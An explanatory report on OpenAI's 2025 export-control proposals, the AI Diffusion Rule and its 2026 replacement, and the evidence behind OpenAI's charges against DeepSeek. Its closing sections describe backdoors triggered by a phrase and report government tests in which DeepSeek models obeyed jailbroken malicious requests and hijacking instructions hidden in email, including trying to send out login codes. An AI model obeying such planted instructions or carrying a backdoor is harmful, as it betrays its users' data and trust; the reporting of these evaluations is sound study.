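# OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan: tiered AI exports and "democratic AI"

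## What OpenAI sent to the White House, and the export rule it set out to change

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House a 15-page submission with proposals for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked the government to keep but loosen a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to American AI chips. He also warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and urged Washington to promote American AI abroad as "democratic AI".

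### The request and the reply

The Action Plan began with an executive order. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in the wording that the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, printed a week later. The order gave the president's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. (Lehane put the sentence at the head of the submission but lost a word on the way: in his version the policy is to enhance "America's global dominance".)

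On 6 February, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), invited public comments on almost any AI topic, including export controls. Comments were due by 15 March and limited to 15 pages. Everyone who replied had to agree that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", which makes it hard to prove any one company's influence on the finished plan.

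OpenAI used all 15 pages allowed and filed two days before the deadline. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the online archive of the federal office that collected the replies, holds 10,068 of them, excluding duplicates. Probably few other respondents had OpenAI's access to the administration. In an interview for Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, Lehane said he had been at the White House the week before and had held many meetings with administration officials about AI policy.

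The submission contains five proposals:

- **State laws.** Lehane asked for federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. AI companies that volunteered to work with the government on testing would get relief from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. He counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, and conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.
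- **Export controls.** The government should keep the three-tier system, admit more countries to the top tier, and use export policy to win markets as well as to hold back China.
- **Copyright.** Washington should defend the view that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, the doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers can use such data and American ones can't, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
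- **Infrastructure.** He wanted tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres, faster permits, and a National Transmission Highway Act to build power lines, fibre and gas pipelines.
- **Government adoption.** Federal agencies should buy AI faster. Security approval for an AI provider took 12 to 18 months, against one to three in the commercial world. They should also pay for custom models trained on classified data.

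The five share the argument that America leads China in AI, but that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Lehane's evidence was R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had recently released. He rated it "at best on par with several US models" and took it as a gauge of the race. He didn't measure the gap at two points in time, so "narrowing" rests largely on one release. He then listed four Chinese advantages. As an authoritarian state, China can marshal resources quickly, and it can export AI through its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure. The other two advantages come from laws in democratic countries, namely American state laws on AI and copyright rules that Chinese developers would ignore. OpenAI wanted relief from both sets of laws, so the argument suited its interests very well, though it could still be right.

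OpenAI's tone had also changed. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an AI licensing agency and independent audits, according to Axios. Lehane now told Axios, "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity."

### What OpenAI meant by "democratic AI"

Lehane defined democratic AI as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for", and named three. The first is a "free market promoting free and fair competition that drives innovation". The second is freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools "as they see fit", provided that they keep to "clear, common-sense technical standards" on safety and answer for it when they don't. The third is preventing governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", or to threaten or coerce other states.

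The principles give freedom to companies and their customers and restrain governments. They don't include elections, courts or a public say over AI. Apart from the word "fair", nothing in them restrains a company that amasses power.

The three principles come almost word for word from OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the "Economic Blueprint" published on 13 January. Lehane's only change was to add "technical" before "standards". The Blueprint had already proposed preemption of state laws in exchange for voluntary testing, and critics noted how little OpenAI gave up in return. *Star Spangled AI*, a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasted the Blueprint with the company's calls for government oversight two years earlier. The Blueprint's export proposal was simpler than the submission's. It called for sharing advanced models with "US allies and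 partner nations" and limiting their export to "adversary nations", with no group in between.

Altman had already used the term "democratic AI" in a *Washington Post* op-ed of 25 July 2024, where he defined it mainly by its opposite. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes his argument that either the United States and its allies build a global AI that spreads the benefits, or authoritarian powers use AI to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. He called for better security, more data centres and power plants, new international norms, and a "commercial diplomacy policy". In the extracts printed in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), that policy meant "clarity" about export controls and about which chips foreign data centres could house. His remark that infrastructure "is destiny" later became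 a chapter title in the Blueprint, and the submission's pages on exports repeatedly use the phrase "commercial diplomacy".

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

On 13 January 2025, the same day the Blueprint came out and a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, wrote the rule.

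The export rule grew out of a problem with the Gulf states. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that Washington extended its chip controls beyond China in 2023 to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, because it feared that Chinese firms would get computing power there. The Emirati company G42 eventually obtained Nvidia chips, but only after months of talks in which it dropped its Chinese investments, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. American officials liked the result and wanted a standard procedure that could produce it elsewhere.

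Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries, while helping American AI to spread. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed the second aim as a wish that "the world's AI runs on American rails". OpenAI used the phrase "American rails" two months later.

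The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country. Eighteen allies got nearly free access: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers based there needed only to sign a one-time certificate, promising among other things not to pass the chips on without permission. Officials would presume against granting any licence for Macau or for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same presumption applied to companies based in those places, wherever they operated.

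All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip computing power in US export rules) for the whole of 2025 to 2027, according to the archived regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, converts the cap into 49,901 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the industry's yardstick. Officials would normally approve licences for exports within the cap and would refuse any above it.

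Fifty thousand H100s cost about $1.25 billion, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 chips of an older, weaker type, so the cap was not small by 2023 standards. But newer chips use it up faster. Harithas calculated that it would cover only 13,192 of Nvidia's upcoming GB300s. The permitted computing power stays the same, but it is worth less as the frontier advances.

There were several ways to get more:

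- **Small orders.** Any one buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without touching the country cap. The limit applied to each buyer, not to each country, and the White House expected the great majority of orders to fit under it.
- **An agreement between governments.** A country that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its cap, to about 100,000 chips.
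- **Approval for a local company.** A firm like G42 could apply to become a "national validated end user". If it met strict security standards and removed Chinese chips and networking gear from its supply chain, it could build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of computing power in a country by 2027, outside the cap. CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025), an explainer from the Council on Foreign Relations, described the intent behind the limit: such a company could train a model about a year behind the best.

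American and allied cloud companies could qualify as "universal validated end users", which let them build data centres almost anywhere with a single approval, within limits. An American company had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 allies together, and it could place no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home, and could place at most 250,000 in the middle tier as a whole and at most 70,000 in a single middle-tier country such as India. Those 70,000 would exceed India's country cap but would not count against it. A deal with a big American cloud company could therefore bring a middle-tier country more chips than all its ordinary licences combined.

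The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Closed weights, which the developer keeps private, needed an export licence if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The Carnegie Endowment noted that no existing model met that threshold. American and allied companies could still hold such weights in their own secure facilities outside the barred tier, but officials would by default refuse licences for companies based elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, were exempt. The threshold also rose as open-weight models improved, so a closed model needed no licence once an open one matched its ability.

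None of the caps were in force when OpenAI wrote in March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before that period ended.

### Would the middle tier turn to China?

Nvidia and Oracle, which sell chips and cloud services, lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies had a clear commercial interest, but they also had a strategic argument. According to CFR's account of industry's concerns, Oracle's Ken Glueck argued that such low caps would allow Huawei to take the middle tier's market, as it had done with 5G telephone networks a decade before.

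Biden's officials replied that China had few AI chips to sell, since it could not meet its own demand and was still smuggling in Western ones, and that Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Harithas, a critic of the rule, agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term and put it one to two generations behind. On the evidence of early 2025, the objection was weak as a claim about chips, though it would get stronger as Chinese production grew.

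Harithas worried instead that middle-tier countries might band together and build a modest AI industry that depended on neither the United States nor China. Altman had ruled out this third option. The rule's exemption for open-weight models gave these countries a reason to build on them, and China, through DeepSeek and others, was the most prolific contributor of such models. This worry is harder to answer than Glueck's objection, because a country can download a Chinese model without importing Chinese chips. The rule did not last long enough to test Harithas's forecast.

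Defenders of the rule replied that few countries had ever planned data centres on such a scale. Harithas thought this overlooked how the rule would feel to other countries. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it would probably have lost.

The rule also had supporters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead with it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected his company to meet the rule's security standards. OpenAI asked the new administration to keep the three tiers but shrink the middle one.

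## The proposal to sort countries into three tiers

The Biden rule mostly assigned countries to tiers by name. Lehane kept the three tiers but wanted to sort countries by how they used AI and whether they had let American chips leak to China. He named no country for either of the upper tiers.

Lehane borrowed his reasoning from sales, where a company's "total addressable market" is everyone who could conceivably buy its product and its "serviceable addressable market" is the part it can realistically reach. His total market was the world "less the PRC and its few allies". The reachable part was the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails", and he wanted the government to get as many of them as possible to commit.

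### Who belongs where

Tier I would include American allies, plus other countries that commit to democratic AI principles by deploying AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens" and present a "relatively low risk" of passing chips on. Tier I countries could buy American chips without a national limit, but Lehane suggested security conditions for their data centres. Operators could not deal with the armed forces or intelligence services of Tier III countries. They also could not use Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, or Chinese models that put privacy and security at risk. Companies based in Tier I would have to keep corporate control. Operators would also have to protect model weights, guard against hackers and vet their staff, ideally to a standard that all Tier I governments share.

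Tier II would shrink to countries with "a history of failing to prevent" American chips and other technology from reaching Tier III. A buyer there could still get advanced chips if it met the Tier I conditions and added tighter corporate governance and technical protection against diversion. Lehane's example of such protection was "hardware-enabled mechanisms", features built into a chip that could, for instance, report its location. These mechanisms weren't ready, and elsewhere in the chapter he asked the government to help companies develop and commercialise them.

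A Tier II country would move up to Tier I by adopting democratic AI principles and getting better at stopping diversion. The US government would help it strengthen its security programmes and would set up a "transparent process" to evaluate its readiness. Lehane proposed no measure of readiness, no deadline and no way to move a country down.

Tier III, which includes China, would get no access to "democratic AI systems". Lehane suggested extending the existing chip controls to more of the chips needed to run models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. The controls could later cover components for making AI chips and data centres.

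| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 18 named allies | Allies, plus countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of diversion |
| Middle tier | All countries in neither of the other tiers | Only countries with a history of diversion |
| Bottom tier | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China and countries aligned with the CCP; elsewhere, China and countries under a US arms embargo |
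| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s per middle-tier country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions | None |
| How a middle-tier country gets more chips | An agreement with Washington doubles its cap | Its buyers meet stricter security conditions, or the country moves up to Tier I |
| Model weights | Licences for the most powerful closed models | Controls "if any", balanced against the spread of American models |

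Lehane's measures for Tier I included ending country caps, although the Diffusion Rule had never capped its top tier. The change would have mattered to the countries he wanted to promote, and to Tier II, because he applied the same measures there.

### India, Malaysia and an autocracy with a clean record

India would have gained a lot, because it would probably have moved from the capped middle tier to OpenAI's Tier I if it had made the commitment and American officials had considered the risk of diversion low.

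Lehane's test concerns how a country uses AI, so a democracy would not automatically pass. An elected government that used facial recognition against protesters might fail. Lehane expected the US government to set out the principles, but he did not say who would judge whether a country followed them. A public finding that India uses AI undemocratically would cause a diplomatic row, so officials would have good reason never to make one. A country might then pass just by signing up to the principles.

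Malaysia is a harder case, and the evidence grew much stronger after Lehane wrote. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compared Chinese and Taiwanese customs records in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because China records a product's country of origin and Taiwan records its next stop, so a server sent through Malaysia is recorded as an import from Taiwan in China but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan. But the servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The customs category also covers servers that anyone may legally sell to China, so the figures can't show exactly how many held restricted chips. From wider data, much of it private, Nanos and colleagues concluded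 that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

On this evidence Malaysia belongs in Tier II. Lehane didn't specify how much leakage counts as a "history", or whether a government that was fooled is treated the same as one that ignored the leakage. His definitions also overlap. Thailand is a US treaty ally, which should put it in Tier I, but the Commerce Department named it as a diversion risk in November 2026, which points to Tier II. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China.

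The three tiers have no place for some countries, such as a monarchy without elections whose customs service has never let a chip through to China. If it isn't an American ally and won't promise its citizens more freedom, it doesn't qualify for Tier I. Its clean record keeps it out of Tier II, and it isn't in Tier III if it is under no embargo and doesn't side with Beijing. Lehane's market estimate leaves room for such a country, because his total market is larger than the part that prefers democratic rails. Under the tiers, a country that has leaked chips would be better off, since it could buy under conditions and later move up a tier.

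The obvious fix is to let the monarchy sign the principles and join Tier I, but the principles would then exclude hardly any countries. OpenAI soon faced a similar real case in its data-centre deal in the United Arab Emirates.

Lehane defined Tier III inconsistently. He first described it as China and "a small cohort of countries aligned with the CCP", but two pages later as China and any other country "subject to a US arms embargo". The embargo list has more than 20 countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Libya and Sudan are on it for reasons that have little to do with China, and a country can be aligned with China without being under an embargo. The embargo list is public, but someone would have to judge which countries are aligned, and Lehane again didn't say who.

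### Anthropic and Nvidia on either side

On 30 April 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI's submission, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argues that chips improve so quickly that a country stuck with old ones falls further behind every year, and that by 2027 its training costs could be ten times higher than those of a country with the best American hardware. It also cites DeepSeek as evidence that chip controls were working, because DeepSeek had relied on chips from before the controls and needed two to four times as much power for similar results. Lehane had used DeepSeek to argue that America's lead was shrinking, which could also be true.

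Anthropic's main worry was smuggling. It described cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and others packed alongside live lobsters. It objected to the licence exemption for orders of up to 1,700 H100s, about $40 million worth, because smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit.

A single buyer couldn't have done this within the rules, because the limit covered all its shipments in a calendar year, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. But ten shell companies could together have brought in 17,000 H100s a year, and Anthropic warned that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. It wanted a lower limit and more money for enforcement. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres have more chips,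 but only through agreements between governments that prevent smuggling.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the burden of proof. OpenAI would have trusted a country until it leaked chips, while Anthropic would have limited a country until it showed it could keep them. Under OpenAI's approach, smugglers could move to a country with a clean record, so countries would always be put in the middle tier too late. Anthropic's approach would delay honest buyers in dozens of countries to catch a few dishonest ones. The smuggling evidence supports Anthropic's position on this point, but its approach had diplomatic drawbacks that it hardly addressed in its statement.

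Nvidia opposed the rule outright and, like Oracle, worried about losing customers to Huawei. Kharon, a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls, called Nvidia the most notable AI company to speak out.

All three positions suited the companies that held them. The caps would have limited Nvidia's sales. Anthropic, which sells models rather than chips, stood to gain if Chinese rivals ran short of computing power. OpenAI was about to start building data centres abroad, and its proposal would have opened most of the world to those centres while keeping China out.

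### From the rescission to the rule of November 2026

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and the bureau promised a replacement.

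OpenAI's scheme would have met most of that complaint by moving most of those countries up to the first tier. But the countries left in the second tier would have had more reason to feel insulted, since each would have been there for its own failings.

The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime the administration loosened controls on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing Chinese licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming it would deny them. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by July the telecoms company ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the firms with permission to buy H200s. Lehane had instead asked the government to keep, and perhaps expand, the existing controls on Tier III.

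News reports in March 2026 described a stricter draft of the replacement. By August, the administration was working on a "cut-down AI diffusion rule", according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. One part that survived is the licence exception for advanced chip manufacturing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lehane had asked the government to keep that exception.

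The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Exports to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company need no licence, but the exporter must file reports, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with these chips without the licence its Malaysian competitors need.

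Under the older controls, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could rent one in another country, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of this renting. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it required buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not transfer chips elsewhere through cloud services.

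Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. An H100 counts for about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is roughly 758 H100s, worth $18 million at the price Anthropic used, or about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

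Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

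### How close this comes to OpenAI's Tier II

The five-country list broadly resembles OpenAI's Tier II. The government chose these few countries for their risk of diversion, and they can still buy chips, subject to conditions but no national cap. The list includes Malaysia but not India. BIS judges present risk, while Lehane looked to past failures, but in practice both would rely on the same evidence.

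The rule differs from OpenAI's plan in several ways. Its middle group includes more than the five countries, since the rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries. American ownership counts for much more under the rule than in OpenAI's plan, where a buyer in Tier II had to meet the extra conditions whoever owned it. Lehane offered countries prone to leaks help and promotion to a higher tier, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or lower their status in the export-control system.

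Above all, the new rule has no democratic criterion. Brazil and Indonesia elect their governments but were still put on the list. The US government can classify countries without judging how they use AI, which avoids the hardest problem in Lehane's scheme.

None of this shows that OpenAI influenced the rule. Nvidia and Oracle also wanted the caps removed, and concern about diversion goes back to the Biden rule and earlier. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the text. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

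The timing points to a more recent cause, a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of sending Nvidia chips on to China, according to Stan. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List of foreign companies under special export restrictions, as Shilov (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The scandal doesn't explain everything, because the plan to restrict remote access was already in the news in August. Better evidence of OpenAI's influence would be a feature that set its proposal apart from those of Nvidia and Anthropic. The most distinctive feature was the democratic test, which the government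 left out.

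## The description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled"

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund that financed it. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, put R1 on a par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 18 percent.

Lehane used DeepSeek as his main example of what democratic AI faced. He made six accusations in three sentences, and the only source he linked there was a security evaluation of DeepSeek and other reasoning models by the network company Cisco. Such an evaluation can show how a model behaves, but not who finances or directs the company that developed it.

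| Charge | Lehane's evidence | What the charge concerns |
|---|---|---|
| State subsidy | None | The company |
| State control | None | The company |
| A legal duty to hand over user data | "Chinese law", with no statute named | The app and other services that DeepSeek runs |
| Using that data to train systems "for the CCP's use" | None | The app and other services that DeepSeek runs |
| The CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models | A comparison with Huawei | The app at any time, the weights only before release |
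| Greater willingness to give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud | The Cisco evaluation | The app and the weights |

The last column matters because R1 is an open-weight model. A hospital in Ohio that types patient notes into DeepSeek's app sends them to China. If the hospital downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers, DeepSeek receives nothing that the Chinese government could demand. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's users give up their privacy partly because it is "freely available". This is backwards for the weights, because their free availability lets the hospital keep its data.

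Downloading gives less protection against manipulation. The hospital's copy stays the same even if DeepSeek changes the model behind its app. But before release, a developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code, for example. Even with the whole model, the user would probably not find the flaw. This risk is the strongest support for Lehane's warning against building on DeepSeek in critical infrastructure.

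### What Lehane wanted to ban

Lehane's proposed ban appears in a list of security conditions that "could" apply to data centres in Tier I countries. It covers Chinese-made equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". He did not ask the government to take DeepSeek off American phones or stop Americans from downloading R1. Separately, he wanted a federal body to test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence".

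Press reports simplified OpenAI's position. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that the company wanted DeepSeek out of "governments, military, and intelligence services". Lehane made no such request. He did want to stop Tier I data centres from working with the armed forces and intelligence services of Tier III countries, which TechRadar may have garbled. *OpenAI, Labeling DeepSeek State-Subsidized, Calls for Ban* came closer in its opening sentence, which said only that OpenAI urged the government to "consider" a ban.

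Still, the headlines had some basis, because the condition could have applied widely. On a narrow reading, it bans a Chinese model only if the model both violates privacy and creates security risks. A bank in Tokyo could then keep running R1 in a local data centre, because the weights collect no data. On a broad reading, the condition treats Chinese models in general as violating privacy, and the bank would have to stop. Lehane's earlier passage supports the broad reading, since he had already said that DeepSeek's users give up "privacy and security", without exempting the weights.

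The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, replied on 14 March, the day after OpenAI filed. It called the plan "neo-mercantilist", meaning that the plan used trade policy to strengthen the American state and a favoured company. The first principle of democratic AI is free competition, but OpenAI was asking the government to shut out a competitor. The group also thought that "alignment with democratic values" in practice meant buying OpenAI's product.

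The best answer to the charge of protectionism is that free markets have always had rules against dangerous goods, and that this rule would bind only data centres that want American chips. The Internet Governance Project overstated the case when it wrote that OpenAI wanted Washington to control Americans' access to applications. But a safety rule should apply to whatever is unsafe. Lehane's condition would have allowed an American model that violated its users' privacy but not a Chinese one that did the same. He could have banned any model that failed the government tests he proposed two pages earlier. He didn't, so the charge mostly holds.

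### Subsidy and control

The Internet Governance Project wrote that "DeepSeek is not state-subsidized, and its use is not state-controlled." It gave no more evidence for this than Lehane had given for the opposite claim.

A month later, the House Select Committee on China made the most thorough attempt to prove the state connection. Its members from both parties regarded DeepSeek as a "profound threat", so they had good reason to report any state owner or government grant they found. They reported that a partnership owns 99 percent of DeepSeek, and that Liang controls the company through his majority stake in that partnership. They put the initial funding from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, at $420 million.

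The committee's evidence of subsidy was DeepSeek's location in a Hangzhou development zone, the "Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor". *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) also describes the zone as heavily state-subsidised. A company there may well get cheap premises or tax relief, but the committee identified no payment to DeepSeek, so the charge, though plausible, is unproven. The charge was also an odd one for OpenAI to make, because OpenAI asked Washington to subsidise data centres in the same document.

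The evidence on control is similar. The committee noted that Liang had studied under a researcher whose work includes drone swarms, and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have ties to a state-backed laboratory. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* adds that DeepSeek's Beijing arm was among the thirty main drafters of a 2023 plan for national data security standards, and that Liang advised China's State Council at a forum in January. These facts suggest that the government favours DeepSeek, but they don't show that officials run it. American AI companies also advise their government and help write its standards. Futurism reported that the Chinese government now guards DeepSeek closely as a matter of national security, but saw "no indication" that the party owns or controls it.

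The committee's legal argument was stronger. It cited Chinese rules that require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and developers to keep their algorithms controllable, which in its view lets the authorities change how a model behaves. This supports Lehane's more careful statement that the CCP "could" compel DeepSeek. But the same rules apply to every AI company in China, so they do not make DeepSeek "state-controlled" in a way that distinguishes it from the others. The committee admitted that it could not see how much control the state exercised, and concluded that people must therefore assume that DeepSeek's output serves Beijing. That assumption may be sensible caution for a government office choosing software, but it does not establish that the state controls DeepSeek.

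The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), made stronger claims than the report. The report describes the development zone as explicitly guided by "Xi Jinping Thought", the party's guiding ideology, while the release describes the company's owner as "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought". The report also cites a finding that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive topics, which the release changed to more than 85 percent of its responses.

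### User data

Lehane's best-supported charge against the app concerns user data. According to the House committee, DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and the way a person types, and its own privacy policy says that the data goes to China. Laws there oblige companies to share it with the authorities. The committee also found that DeepSeek sends much of the data without proper encryption, so others could intercept it.

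Nobody has shown that the Chinese government has asked for the data or received it. The security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's login page that links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, but the committee conceded that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed". The committee produced no evidence for Lehane's claim that DeepSeek uses the data to train systems for the party. China's army uses DeepSeek in its military healthcare system, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. But any army can download open weights, and using a model doesn't show that anyone trained it on foreigners' chats.

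The Internet Governance Project objected that no major breach of American security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company that quietly complies with a lawful demand from its own government has not suffered a breach, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. That risk is a good reason to keep sensitive material out of DeepSeek's app, but not to ban the model's weights.

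### What the government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, did the testing that Lehane asked for. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the results apply to the downloadable models and not to the app.

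Some tests covered jailbreaking, in which a user words a forbidden request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Other tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as email, that a model reads while working as an agent for an honest user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In one test that Ticong describes, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

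These large gaps support Lehane's charge that DeepSeek's models more readily help with harmful activities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the measurements as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI warned that they "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, but no plausible measurement error would account for a gap between 94 and 8 percent.

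Lehane's explanation, that the behaviour reflects the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property, is less convincing. If it were right, other Chinese models should share the weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from a Beijing company and found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. GLM-5.2 also refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. However, it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused when CAISI set it to develop software exploits as an agent. A more likely explanation for DeepSeek's results is that the company put less work into safeguards.

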